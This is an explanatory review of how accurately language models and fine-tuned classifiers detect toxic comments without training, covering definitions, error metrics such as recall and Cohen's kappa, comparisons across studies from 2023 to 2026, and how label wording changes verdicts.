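# Can large language models such as GPT-4 and Llama detect toxicity reliably? Accuracy without training, sensitivity to labels, and errors on young people's speech

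## What toxicity detection is and how its accuracy is counted

Toxicity detection is the task of automatically deciding whether a written message is toxic. The system usually receives a single comment without the surrounding conversation, and it returns either a yes or no or a score that someone later converts into a yes or no. Publishers use the results to sort comments for their moderators and to let readers hide the most toxic ones. Social scientists use them to measure how hostile a conversation is, and AI developers use them to filter training text and evaluate what their models write.

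Researchers check a detector by comparing its verdicts with human labels. One source of these labels is Civil Comments, an archive of comments posted under news articles. Several crowd raters, most often four, read each comment on its own and chose between "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic". A comment is labeled toxic if at least half of its raters chose "toxic" or "very toxic", and a detector is counted as correct when it matches the label. Of the 1.25 million comments from this archive that Yue and Vance (2026) studied in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, 7.6% are labeled toxic.

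### Toxicity and its neighbours

Most studies take their definition of toxicity from Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind Perspective API, which has long been the standard service for scoring toxicity. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. An invented example is "Only an idiot could write this. Go and annoy some other forum."

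The definition has two parts, that a comment is rude and that it makes people leave, and both have caused problems. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Jigsaw's instructions let raters label a comment toxic if it met either part, so rudeness alone could be enough. They also doubt that toxic comments make people leave, citing an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time those people spent on the site. This suggests that toxic material keeps some readers on the site while driving others away.

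Several other terms cover nearby ground:

- Hate speech attacks people for who they are. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* ties it to identity factors such as religion, race or gender, and adds that international human rights law has no universal definition of it. Example: "Women are too stupid for this game. Ban them all."
- Offensive language can be much broader. *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (2019), which set out the labels for a collection of tweets called OLID, includes all profanity, whether or not it has a target. Example: "This bloody update broke my damn save file again." It is hard to picture anyone leaving a discussion over that.
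- Harassment causes annoyance, distress or fear, sometimes through repetition, in the definition that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!*, gave their raters. Example: "Block me all you like, I'll just make another account." No word in it is rude.
- Cyberbullying is repeated behaviour meant to scare, anger or shame someone, according to UNICEF's *Cyberbullying*. Example: "Nice photo, we all voted on it again today." Sent once, this might pass for a compliment. Sent by six classmates every morning, it is bullying, and a detector that reads one message at a time cannot count the mornings.

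The same message can fall under several of these terms, and researchers define them differently. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (Hosseini Moghaddam, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) compared the labels of 18 English datasets. One dataset limits "hate speech" to threats and incitement to violence and labels humiliation, discrimination and insults "offensive language", while others call all of it hate speech. *A Survey on Automatic Online Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (2024) reports that posts labelled as hate speech in one study are labelled as abusive language in another. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) uses "toxicity" as an umbrella term for hate speech, abusive language and sexual harassment.

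A detector built for toxicity but tested on hate-speech labels will be marked wrong wherever the two concepts differ, even if it detects toxicity perfectly.

### Three kinds of detector

Perspective API has run as a free service since 2017. A client sends a short text and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and can also request scores for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) describe the model that Jigsaw built for the service. They first trained it on a mixture of web text and billions of online comments, then on 38 million records, mostly in English, that human annotators had labelled for toxicity. The model reads raw bytes instead of words from a fixed vocabulary, which helps it handle misspellings and emojis.

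Perspective's documentation, as a user quotes it on GitHub, says a score of 0.8 means that eight out of ten people would find the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues dispute this, writing that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic, unlike any real comment section. Jigsaw also retrained the model without giving researchers fixed versions to use. When one team used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of texts for testing language models, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%.

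A fine-tuned classifier starts as a fairly small pretrained language model, typically BERT or a relative such as RoBERTa. Its developers then train it further on messages that people have labelled, until it reproduces those labels. Many such classifiers are free to download, and a user can keep one version unchanged for years. Yue and Vance use one of them, Detoxify, which was trained on data that Jigsaw released, as a stand-in for Perspective. A fine-tuned classifier picks up the conventions of the people who labelled its training data, which helps when the same people labelled the test data but may hurt elsewhere.

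A general language model such as GPT-4o, Llama or Claude needs no training for the task. The user writes an instruction that defines toxicity, pastes in the comment and asks for a one-letter answer or a rating. This is called zero-shot classification, or few-shot if the instruction includes a handful of labelled examples. Yue and Vance gave Claude Haiku 5.5 the same four answer options that the Civil Comments raters had. Anyone can change what such a detector looks for by editing one sentence of the instruction, so two people who believe they are measuring the same thing can easily end up with different detectors.

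The choice between these tools has become urgent because Perspective is shutting down. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the company accepted access requests only until February 2026 and will keep the service active until December 31, 2026. Jigsaw attributes the closure to evolving AI capabilities and lower demand for a standalone tool, and it offers no direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 50 that used it to measure online discourse. At its peak, the service handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million text snippets, but after the shutdown nobody will be able to use it to score new texts or recheck old results. Yue and Vance expect language models to be used for the next round of measurements.

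### Counting the errors

Suppose human raters label 760 of 10,000 comments toxic, the same share as in Civil Comments. A detector flags 608 of those 760, and also 1,386 of the 9,240 harmless ones.

Recall is the share of toxic comments that the detector flags, here 608 out of 760, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless comments that it flags, here 1,386 out of 9,240, or 15%. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, here 608 out of 1,994, or about 30%. About seven in ten flags are therefore false alarms, even though the recall and false-positive rate sound respectable.

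F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Here it is 0.44. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a classifier with high recall but poor precision still gets a low F1.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that match the human label, is 84.6%. That is worse than doing nothing. A detector that never flagged a single comment would score 92.4%, because that is the share of harmless comments. Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of free credit. If the detector had scattered its 1,994 flags at random, it would still have agreed with the human label on about 75.5% of comments. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

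κ = (0.846 − 0.755) ÷ (1 − 0.755) ≈ 0.37

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance alone would give.

Another example applies the same detector, with the same recall and false-positive rate, to a test set of 10,000 comments, half of them toxic.

| | 760 of 10,000 toxic | 5,000 of 10,000 toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments flagged | 608 | 4,000 |
| Harmless comments flagged | 1,386 | 750 |
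| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 15% | 15% |
| Precision | 30% | 84% |
| F1 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.37 | 0.65 |

The detector is the same, but it has fewer harmless comments to get wrong. If *p* is the share of toxic messages, *R* is recall and *F* is the false-positive rate, precision is *pR* ÷ (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*). When *p* is small, false positives from the harmless majority make up most of the denominator. To raise precision to just 50% in the 760-comment case, with recall still at 80%, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 15% to about 6.6%.

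The share of toxic messages varies widely between test sets, often because of how the messages were collected. Among the collections Yue and Vance use, the toxic or abusive share runs from 7.6% in the news comments to 43.3% in conversations from the social network Gab, which were found by searching for hateful keywords. F1 and kappa scores from these two sets therefore cannot be compared directly. Recall and the false-positive rate are easier to compare, though not perfectly, since a keyword search also changes which harmless messages end up in the set.

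Recall and the false-positive rate also depend on the cut-off, the score at which a detector flags a message. Yue and Vance ran Detoxify on the news comments with a cut-off of 0.6, and it flagged 3.8% of them, with a recall of 35% and a false-positive rate of 1.2%. When they lowered the cut-off until Detoxify flagged 7.6% of the comments, the same share as the raters, recall rose to 54% and the false-positive rate to 3.8%. Recall is hard to interpret without the false-positive rate, because any detector can reach 100% recall by flagging everything.

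### The human label is a measurement too

All of these figures treat the human label as the truth, but raters disagree about what is toxic. Yue and Vance picked one rater at random for each comment and scored that person against the majority of the comment's other raters, as if the person were a detector. Kappa was 0.43, recall about 60% and the false-positive rate 6.5%. At those rates, when a single rater flags a comment as toxic, the majority of the others agree less than half the time. A detector with a kappa of 0.43 on these comments performs about as well as one human, so a kappa of 1 is a strange target.

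Raters disagree partly by chance and partly because of who they are. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about comments drawn at random from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. Young adults, LGBTQ+ people and people who had been harassed were more likely to call a comment toxic. Li and colleagues also start from evidence that young people and adults judge differently. A majority vote reduces these differences to a single label, so the score doesn't reflect the minority's view.

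Toxicity labels also depend on what the raters can see. The original raters of 9,903 replies in Civil Comments saw each reply alone and called 7.2% of them toxic. A second group, who also saw the comment each reply answered, called 1.2% toxic. A detector that matched one group perfectly would look poor when scored against the other, though neither group is obviously wrong.

### Three senses of "reliable"

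A detector can be reliable in three senses. It can be accurate, meaning that its verdicts match human labels. It can be stable, meaning that it gives a message the same verdict when somebody rewords the instruction. It can also be equally accurate across different kinds of speakers and ways of writing.

A detector can be consistent with itself and still agree poorly with people. When Yue and Vance had Claude Haiku 5.5 label some 60,000 comments a second time with the same instruction, only 2.4% of its verdicts changed, and kappa between the two runs was 0.93. Kappa between Haiku and the human raters was about 0.25. Repeating an identical instruction is the easiest test of stability, however, and rewording the instruction would be a harder one.

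Equal accuracy is the easiest of the three to miss, because kappa and F1 depend only on the totals. Yue and Vance prove that a given kappa puts almost no limit on where in a collection the errors fall. In a made-up example, two equally large groups of people write comments, and 10% of each group's comments are toxic. A detector finds 80% of the toxic comments in both groups and wrongly flags 8% of the harmless ones in both. Its kappa is 0.58. A second detector has the same recall but wrongly flags 2% of one group's harmless comments and 14% of the other's. Its kappa and every other overall score are the same as the first detector's, but members of one group face seven times as many false alarms as members of the other.

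## How well verdicts given without training match human raters

Researchers have tested agreement with human labels more than the other two senses of reliability because the test is easy to run. A script sends the model a few thousand labelled messages, one at a time, with the same instruction, and has it choose between answers such as 0 for harmless and 1 for harmful. Many testers set the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to zero.

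Some testers ask the model for a rating instead, for example from 1 to 10, and choose the cut-off later. If they choose it using the same messages they use for the final score, that score comes out somewhat too high.

### Tests from 2023 to 2025

Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023) ran one of the early comparisons in *Watch Your Language*. They drew 5,000 toxic and 5,000 harmless comments from a set that Kumar, Kelley and colleagues had collected from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan for their survey of raters. Five people had rated each comment on a five-point scale, and a comment counted as toxic if the median rating was "moderately toxic" or higher. The researchers gave each model Jigsaw's definition of toxicity and asked for a rating from 1 to 10 with a reason.

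| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Perspective API, cut-off 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Perspective API, cut-off 0.7 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.40 |

The language models beat Perspective, but by less than the F1 column suggests. When half of the comments are toxic, a detector that flags everything has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.67. Perspective's F1 of 0.64 is lower, which suggests that the cut-off of 0.5 was too high for these comments. The area under the ROC curve does not depend on a cut-off, because it is the chance that a detector scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. On this measure, Perspective reached 0.76, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini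 Pro reached between 0.77 and 0.81.

GPT-4 is far larger than GPT-3, but its F1 was only 0.03 higher, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that language models may have reached a plateau on this task. GPT-4's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 32% of the harmless comments. Only 32% of the answers from the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 were in a form that a program could read. On those, its F1 was 0.68, hardly better than it would get by flagging every comment.

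The same researchers gave GPT-3.5 the written rules of 95 Reddit communities and asked whether it would remove a given comment. Median accuracy was 64% and median precision 83%. This task differs from detecting toxicity, since moderators also remove polite comments. In r/askscience, where moderators often need expert knowledge to decide, accuracy was 38.5%.

In *Moderating Harm*, Muminovic (2025) tested newer models on 5,080 YouTube comments in English, Arabic and Indonesian. The comments came from four videos about gaming, lifestyle, food and music. Muminovic kept a video only if more than 20% of a first batch of 1,000 comments were abusive. Muminovic and a software engineering graduate both labelled every comment and settled disagreements by discussion. They called a comment harmful if it contained bullying, sustained harassment, severe personal insults or death-related threats. By this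 definition, 26.3% of the comments were harmful.

The prompt required a 0 or a 1 to indicate whether the comment contained "cyberbullying, harassment, or harmful language". It defined none of these terms.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate | Harmful comments missed (of 1,334) | False alarms (of 3,746) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.887 | 0.841 | 0.863 | 3.8% | 212 | 143 |
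| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.767 | 0.875 | 0.818 | 9.5% | 167 | 354 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.920 | 0.720 | 0.808 | 2.2% | 373 | 83 |

Gemini and Claude had almost the same F1, but Gemini raised four times as many false alarms as Claude, and Claude missed more than twice as many harmful comments as Gemini. Muminovic reports that all three models had trouble with sarcasm, coded insults and mixed-language slang, and that most of the comments they wrongly flagged contained strong language.

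These are high scores. On these comments, GPT-4.1 agreed with the final labels about as well as the two annotators agreed with each other before they talked. Its kappa against the labels, calculated from the counts, is about 0.82, and the annotators' reported kappa was 0.83. However, the annotators' raw agreement of 91% fits a kappa nearer 0.77, given how many comments were harmful.

### Tests of newer models in 2026

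In October 2026, Yue and Vance published a much larger test with a much worse result. They used 1.25 million news comments from 270,967 reply threads under 57,769 articles. They tested seven language models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and five downloadable models such as Llama-3.1-8B. Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B labelled all the comments, and the others labelled a 5% sample of 60,668. The main prompt included the crowd raters' definitions and four answer options.

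The raters called 7.6% of the comments toxic, while Haiku flagged 22.3%, Sonnet 27.1% and Qwen 57%. Such high flag rates lower kappa by themselves, so Yue and Vance also compared all seven models at the raters' rate. They asked the Claude models to rate each comment from 0 to 100, and scored comments for the other models by the probability of the two toxic answers. For each model, they then flagged only the highest-scoring comments, as many as the raters had called toxic.

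| Labeller | Flagged | Recall | False-positive rate | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, own verdicts | 22.3% | 65.1% | 18.8% | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, own verdicts | 27.1% | 74.5% | 23.2% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, own verdicts | 57.0% | 92.2% | 54.1% | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, highest ratings | 7.5% | 38.2% | 5.0% | 0.33 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, highest ratings | 7.5% | 36.6% | 5.2% | 0.31 |
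| Llama-3.1-8B, crowd's flag rate | 7.5% | 35.6% | 5.3% | 0.30 |
| Granite-3.1-8B, crowd's flag rate | 7.5% | 35.2% | 5.3% | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 27B, crowd's flag rate | 7.5% | 31.2% | 5.5% | 0.26 |
| OLMo-2-7B, crowd's flag rate | 7.5% | 29.5% | 5.8% | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, crowd's flag rate | 7.5% | 27.5% | 5.8% | 0.22 |
| A single human rater | 10.0% | 59.5% | 6.5% | 0.43 |

Models do better when they flag the same share of comments as the crowd, but they all still perform well below the single human rater. At that flag rate, the best model, Sonnet, finds fewer than four in ten of the comments that the raters call toxic.

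When Haiku was also shown the comment that each reply answers, it agreed less with human raters, flagging 30.9% of replies with a kappa of 0.18. The raters whose labels were used in this comparison had not seen that comment, but this doesn't explain the worse agreement, since raters who did see it called fewer replies toxic.

A month later, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reported far better agreement on a small sample in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. They needed a toxicity detector for a study of how people argue about AI on Reddit, so three of them, each with at least three years of research on online toxicity, labelled 766 posts and judged 112 (14.6%) toxic. The researchers then gave eight language models Perspective's definition of toxicity and their own rules for borderline cases, such as that criticism of an AI company is harmless unless it becomes rude or insulting.

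| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| GLM-4-32B | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

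With only 112 toxic posts, each one changes recall by almost a percentage point, so the order of the middle rows means little. But the gap between GPT-5-mini and GLM-4-32B is too large to be chance. Given the same instructions, one found nearly every toxic post and the other missed most of them.

Newer and larger models do not reliably agree better with people. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5-mini scored below the older GPT-4o-mini, but GPT-5.4-mini scored above both. *PersonaHate* (2026), which concerns hate speech, compares models by their average F1 on four existing collections. Llama-3.1-70B, from 2024, came first with 81.1%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 80.5% and the newer Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 80.8% and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 73.1%. The labels may partly explain the plateau that Kumar and colleagues suspected in 2023. Even when a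 model understands a comment correctly, it still has to guess what a particular group of raters counted as toxic, and better comprehension gives it no obvious advantage there.

### Why the scores differ so much

An F1 of 0.86 and a kappa of 0.25 can't be compared directly, so the next table gives the same statistics for one model from each test. Where a paper doesn't report a figure, the table uses a value calculated from the paper's counts or rates.

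| Test and model | Toxic share | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, GPT-4 | 50% | 78% | 32% | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Muminovic, GPT-4.1 | 26.3% | 84% | 3.8% | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini | 14.6% | 79% | 5% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Yue and Vance, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7.6% | 65% | 18.8% | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The gap appears in both F1 and kappa, and part of it comes from the difference in the share of toxic comments. If GPT-4.1 kept its recall and false-positive rate from YouTube but only 7.6% of the comments were toxic, its F1 would fall from 0.86 to 0.73 and its kappa from 0.82 to 0.70. If Haiku kept its rates from the news comments but 26.3% were toxic, its F1 would rise from 0.33 to 0.60. The toxic share therefore explains between a quarter and a half of the gap in F1, depending on which model's rates are held fixed.

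The rest comes from the error rates themselves, mainly from false alarms. No model was evaluated on both tests, so the causes cannot be calculated and have to be argued for.

One likely cause is the choice of comments. Muminovic looked for videos where people were piling on someone. Abuse there tends to be blunt, and the harmless comments are probably praise or chatter. News comments are full of arguments between strangers, and many harmless ones sound irritated or address an opponent as "you", which causes many of Haiku's false positives. GPT-4's false-positive rate of 32% in the 2023 test also came from comments that nobody had picked for being clear-cut.

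The studies also settled their labels differently. Muminovic's two annotators discussed each disagreement until they agreed, as did the three researchers on the Reddit study. Before discussion, pairs of the Reddit researchers had kappas of 0.60 to 0.83 on posts from the more heated communities. The news comments mostly had four crowd raters who did not confer. If only one of the four found a comment toxic, it counts as harmless, and a model that flags it has made an error. Pooling more votes makes labels steadier. In a check on 400 machine-written texts, *PersonaHate* reports an average kappa of 0.41 between two human annotators, and a kappa of 0.73 between the majority vote of three annotators and the joint verdict of six AI judges.

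Noisy labels cannot be the whole explanation, though. In the test by Yue and Vance, a single human rater scored 0.43 against the same noisy labels, while the best language model scored 0.33.

The definition of toxicity also affects agreement. Muminovic's annotators looked for severe insults and threats, which are easier to agree on than rudeness. The models tested on Reddit received the rules that the human labellers had worked out among themselves, including rules for hard cases. Haiku also received its crowd raters' exact wording, but it still flagged three times as many comments as they did. That wording left open how rude is too rude, so the model and the raters could share a definition and still apply different thresholds.

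All four collections contain far more toxicity than a large platform does on an ordinary day. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues had native speakers label 540,000 tweets, sampled to represent one day on Twitter in eight languages and four countries. On average across the languages, only 0.29% were hateful. Without examples, GPT-5.1 achieved high recall only with very low precision. If 0.29% of posts were hateful, a detector with GPT-5.4-mini's error rates from the Reddit test would be right in about 4% of its flags.

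A detector that cannot reliably classify individual messages may still rank them well. Tonneau and colleagues ranked the tweets with the best specialised classifier for each language, and about half of the hateful ones were in the top 3.2%. They conclude that such scores are good enough to choose what human moderators read first, which is a much easier task than classifying each message correctly.

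### Comparison with fine-tuned classifiers

On the news comments, small fine-tuned classifiers did better than all seven language models. All rows below use the crowd's flag rate. Sonnet's figures come from the 5% sample and the others from the whole collection.

| Detector | Trained on labels from this archive? | Recall | False-positive rate | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-unbiased | at least partly | 73.2% | 2.2% | 0.71 |
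| s-nlp RoBERTa | at least partly | 73.1% | 2.2% | 0.71 |
| CardiffNLP offensive-language model | no | 56.1% | 3.6% | 0.53 |
| Detoxify | no | 54.2% | 3.8% | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, highest ratings | no | 38.2% | 5.0% | 0.33 |
| Dynabench hate-speech model | no | 18.2% | 6.7% | 0.11 |

The top two scores may be too high, because Yue and Vance took their test comments from the archive's public training file, and these two classifiers may have learned from those comments. Detoxify and the CardiffNLP model, which did not learn from them, are the better comparison. They still beat both Sonnet and the single human rater.

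This advantage has limits, as the last row shows. The Dynabench model did worse than all seven language models. It was trained to detect hate speech, but most toxic news comments are merely rude.

Detoxify runs into the same problem from the other side. On the four hate-speech collections in *PersonaHate* its average F1 was 71.1%, well below the 78.6% of Claude Opus 4.6. The strongest ready-made classifier there was Cardiff-RoBERTa, which its developers had trained on 13 hate-speech datasets. It averaged 78.5%, about level with Opus, but the two were good at different things:

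| Detector | HateXplain (Twitter and Gab) | Davidson (Twitter) | MHS (social media) | HateBenchSet (machine-written) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 71.7 | 90.8 | 68.8 | 82.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 65.8 | 89.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5 | 69.9 | 48.0 | 87.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 79.1 | 83.9 | 72.3 | 89.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro has the best score in the table on HateXplain and by far the worst on MHS, so testing it on only one of these collections would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other. The scores are also higher than they would be in practice, because the researchers removed every message labelled "offensive" and kept only hateful and harmless ones. In the Twitter study, offensive tweets that attack no protected group were the main source of false alarms.

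This pattern probably also explains why Perspective did worse than GPT-4 in 2023 while Detoxify, its stand-in, did better than Claude in 2026. The 2023 labels came from a separate survey with its own scale. The news comments used in 2026 came from an archive that Jigsaw had also used, and their raters applied Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, which favours a classifier trained on similar labels.

General language models can also be fine-tuned, and small ones gain most. After training on 67,452 machine-written examples, Llama-3.1-8B rose from an average F1 of 70.7% to 78.4% on the same four collections, and Llama-3.2-1B rose from 34.2% to 73.1%. Putting a few labelled examples in the prompt takes fewer resources than fine-tuning. According to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey of the field, this can help general models match fine-tuned specialist models on hate-speech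 benchmarks.

A specialist classifier with 184 million parameters, trained on the same machine-written examples, averaged 77.5%. It processed 520 messages a second on one graphics card, about 96 times as fast as Claude Opus 4.6 in the same set-up.

### Implicit toxicity

According to the survey, large commercial models agree well with human moderators when toxicity is explicit. Much toxicity is implicit, however. *When to Invoke* (2026) describes implicit hate speech as harm conveyed through coded language, stereotypes, insinuation or phrasing that depends on context. In the invented example "Funny how things always go missing when that family visits," every word is polite, and the reader has to infer the accusation. The same paper notes that models often miss such cues and rely instead on surface features, such as the mere mention of a demographic group.

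Kumar and colleagues sorted 100 toxic comments that GPT-4 had missed. The largest group contained no explicit attack on anyone. One comment said that there was hunger and illiteracy only in Nigeria. Raters found it toxic, but GPT-4 did not flag it because it insulted no individual. In another 23% of the misses, GPT-4 treated the comment as sarcasm or humour, and in 22% as an opinion, often one phrased as a question.

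GPT-4 also made the opposite error, flagging comments that the raters had judged harmless. Of 100 such comments, 34% contained profanity, slurs or similar language that the raters had found acceptable in context. When the researchers reread the comments, they agreed with GPT-4 rather than the raters in 28% of cases.

These percentages describe only GPT-4's errors. The share of all implicit toxicity that it missed is unknown, because nobody counted the implicit comments it caught. GPT-4 is also an old model. Muminovic found that GPT-4.1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus had trouble with sarcasm and coded insults, which suggests that the weakness persisted in newer models, but that finding also comes from reading through errors, not from a separate score.

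Hate about new topics is similarly hard to detect, since the hostile phrases are not yet familiar. *PersonaHate* includes a test on six topics that arose after most collections were made, including face masks, vaccines and the storming of the US Capitol. Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 3% of the hateful messages about masks, 5% of those about vaccines and 1% of those about the Capitol. It answered almost every question, so refusals do not explain these low rates.

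The definition may have been at fault. The prompt that the same researchers used to label their own data lists race, ethnicity, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability and origin. If the test used that prompt too, its definition didn't cover a message attacking people for wearing masks, and "no" was the correct answer. Either way, training on just 540 labelled examples about the new topics raised Llama-3.1-8B's overall score from 61.0% to 76.7%, higher than that of any commercial model in the test.

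## Choosing the label and writing its definition

Writing a prompt for toxicity detection involves three choices that are easy to confuse: what to call the label (such as "toxic" or "hateful"), whether to define it, and which answers to allow (for example yes or no, a four-step scale, or one label from a list). Researchers often change two of these at once, so nobody can tell which change affected the verdicts. Label sensitivity means that a model's verdict on the same message changes when only the label's name or definition changes.

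### One message, four labels

In an invented example, someone on a cooking forum writes: "Typical vegan, can't answer a simple question. Do us all a favour and log off." The table below applies four definitions to this message. The definition of toxicity is Jigsaw's, and the definition of cyberbullying is UNICEF's. Li, Fan and colleagues (2023) gave the definition of "offensive" to both crowd workers and a language model in *"HOT" ChatGPT*. The definition of hate comes from one of the moderation systems compared in *Policy Over Purpose* (2026).

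| Label | Definition, shortened | What decides the verdict | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make someone leave | The message is rude and tells its reader to leave | Yes |
| Offensive | Hurtful, derogatory or obscene | Nothing is obscene, but "can't answer a simple question" is mildly derogatory | Probably yes |
| Hate | Expresses, incites or promotes hate based on race, gender, religion or another listed trait | Diet is not on the list | No |
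| Cyberbullying | Repeated behaviour meant to scare, anger or shame someone | One message is not repeated behaviour | No |

A different definition of hate reverses the third verdict. Li, Fan and colleagues used a definition of "hateful" that includes language meant to insult the members of a targeted group, without specifying which groups count. Under that definition the message is hateful, because the word "typical" turns a jab at one person into an insult to vegans in general. Two forums could both report that they remove hate and disagree about this message without either making a mistake.

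### Changing the name and the options

Li, Fan and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether each of 3,481 comments on political news was hateful, offensive or toxic. Five crowd workers had answered the same questions about each comment, and their majority answer became the human label. The GPT-3.5 figures below come from a prompt that also asked for a reason.

| Label | Share flagged by the crowd | Share flagged by GPT-3.5 |
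|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 12% | 19% |
| Offensive | 25% | 34% |
| Toxic | 23% | 46% |

The crowd found "offensive" and "toxic" about equally common, while GPT-3.5 used "toxic" far more freely. Of the comments it labelled offensive, GPT-3.5 also labelled 97% toxic, compared with 72% for the crowd. The clause about leaving a discussion seems to have affected its labels. One comment dismissed a news report as false with the hashtag "#fakenews", and GPT-3.5 labelled it toxic but neither hateful nor offensive. Its explanation was that such a comment discourages discussion. That is weak evidence of how it chose the label, since its explanations mostly repeated phrases from the definitions. The experiment also can't separate the effect of a label's name from that of its definition, because both changed together.

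*Respectful or Toxic?* (Plaza-del-Arco, Nozza and Hovy, 2023) varied only the label words and supplied no definition. The researchers gave older models such as BERT and RoBERTa a message followed by "This text is" and checked which of two words the model assigned a higher probability of coming next. They tried 25 pairs of words on eight hate-speech collections. The table shows F1 in per cent for three of the pairs. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless messages.

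| Words offered | F1, harmless messages | F1, hateful messages | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "respectful" or "hateful" | 18.6 | 63.9 | 41.3 |
| "positive" or "hateful" | 34.6 | 48.8 | 41.7 |
| "respectful" or "toxic" | 27.3 | 58.2 | 42.7 |

Replacing "respectful" with "positive" changed the scores more than replacing "hateful" with "toxic" did, even though the first change kept the same word for hateful messages. Macro-F1 hardly changed, so that column alone does not show the shift. All three scores are poor, and these models are long out of date.

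Newer models' labels also depend on which questions are asked together. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven language models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, always with the same definitions. When one prompt asked about both, with offensive language first, the share of tweets labelled offensive rose by 2.7 percentage points and the share labelled hateful by 2.3. The choice of model made a much larger difference, with GPT-5.4 labelling 18.6% of the tweets hateful and GPT-4o-mini 39.8%.

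When a prompt contains a long list of categories, their order can also affect the model's answers. He and Brandt (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, asked open models to sort reports of political events into categories. Reversing the order of the category descriptions in the prompt changed 21.2% of the answers on a set of 312 examples. Every model tested in *Codebook LLMs* (2024) was also sensitive to this order.

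### Whether longer definitions help

In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) changed only the definition, keeping the label "hate speech" and the two possible answers fixed. They collected 20 definitions from research, platform rules, official documents and chatbots, and broke them into 14 building blocks, such as the target, the trait under attack, or a statement that hate can be implicit. They combined these blocks into 17 definitions of varying length. They also tested a prompt with no definition and one with the definition used by each dataset's creators.

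Three small open models labelled 3,901 messages from each of three collections. HateCheck contains artificial test sentences, Learning from the Worst contains messages that people wrote to fool a classifier, and Measuring Hate Speech contains real social media posts. The scores are macro-F1 in per cent.

| Collection and model | No definition | The collection's own | Best of the 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
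| HateCheck, Llama-3-8B | 84.8 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| HateCheck, Mistral-7B | 78.6 | 75.1 | 81.7 |
| HateCheck, Flan-T5-XL | 72.2 | 76.0 | 76.3 |
| Learning from the Worst, Llama-3-8B | 72.1 | 73.9 | 74.2 |
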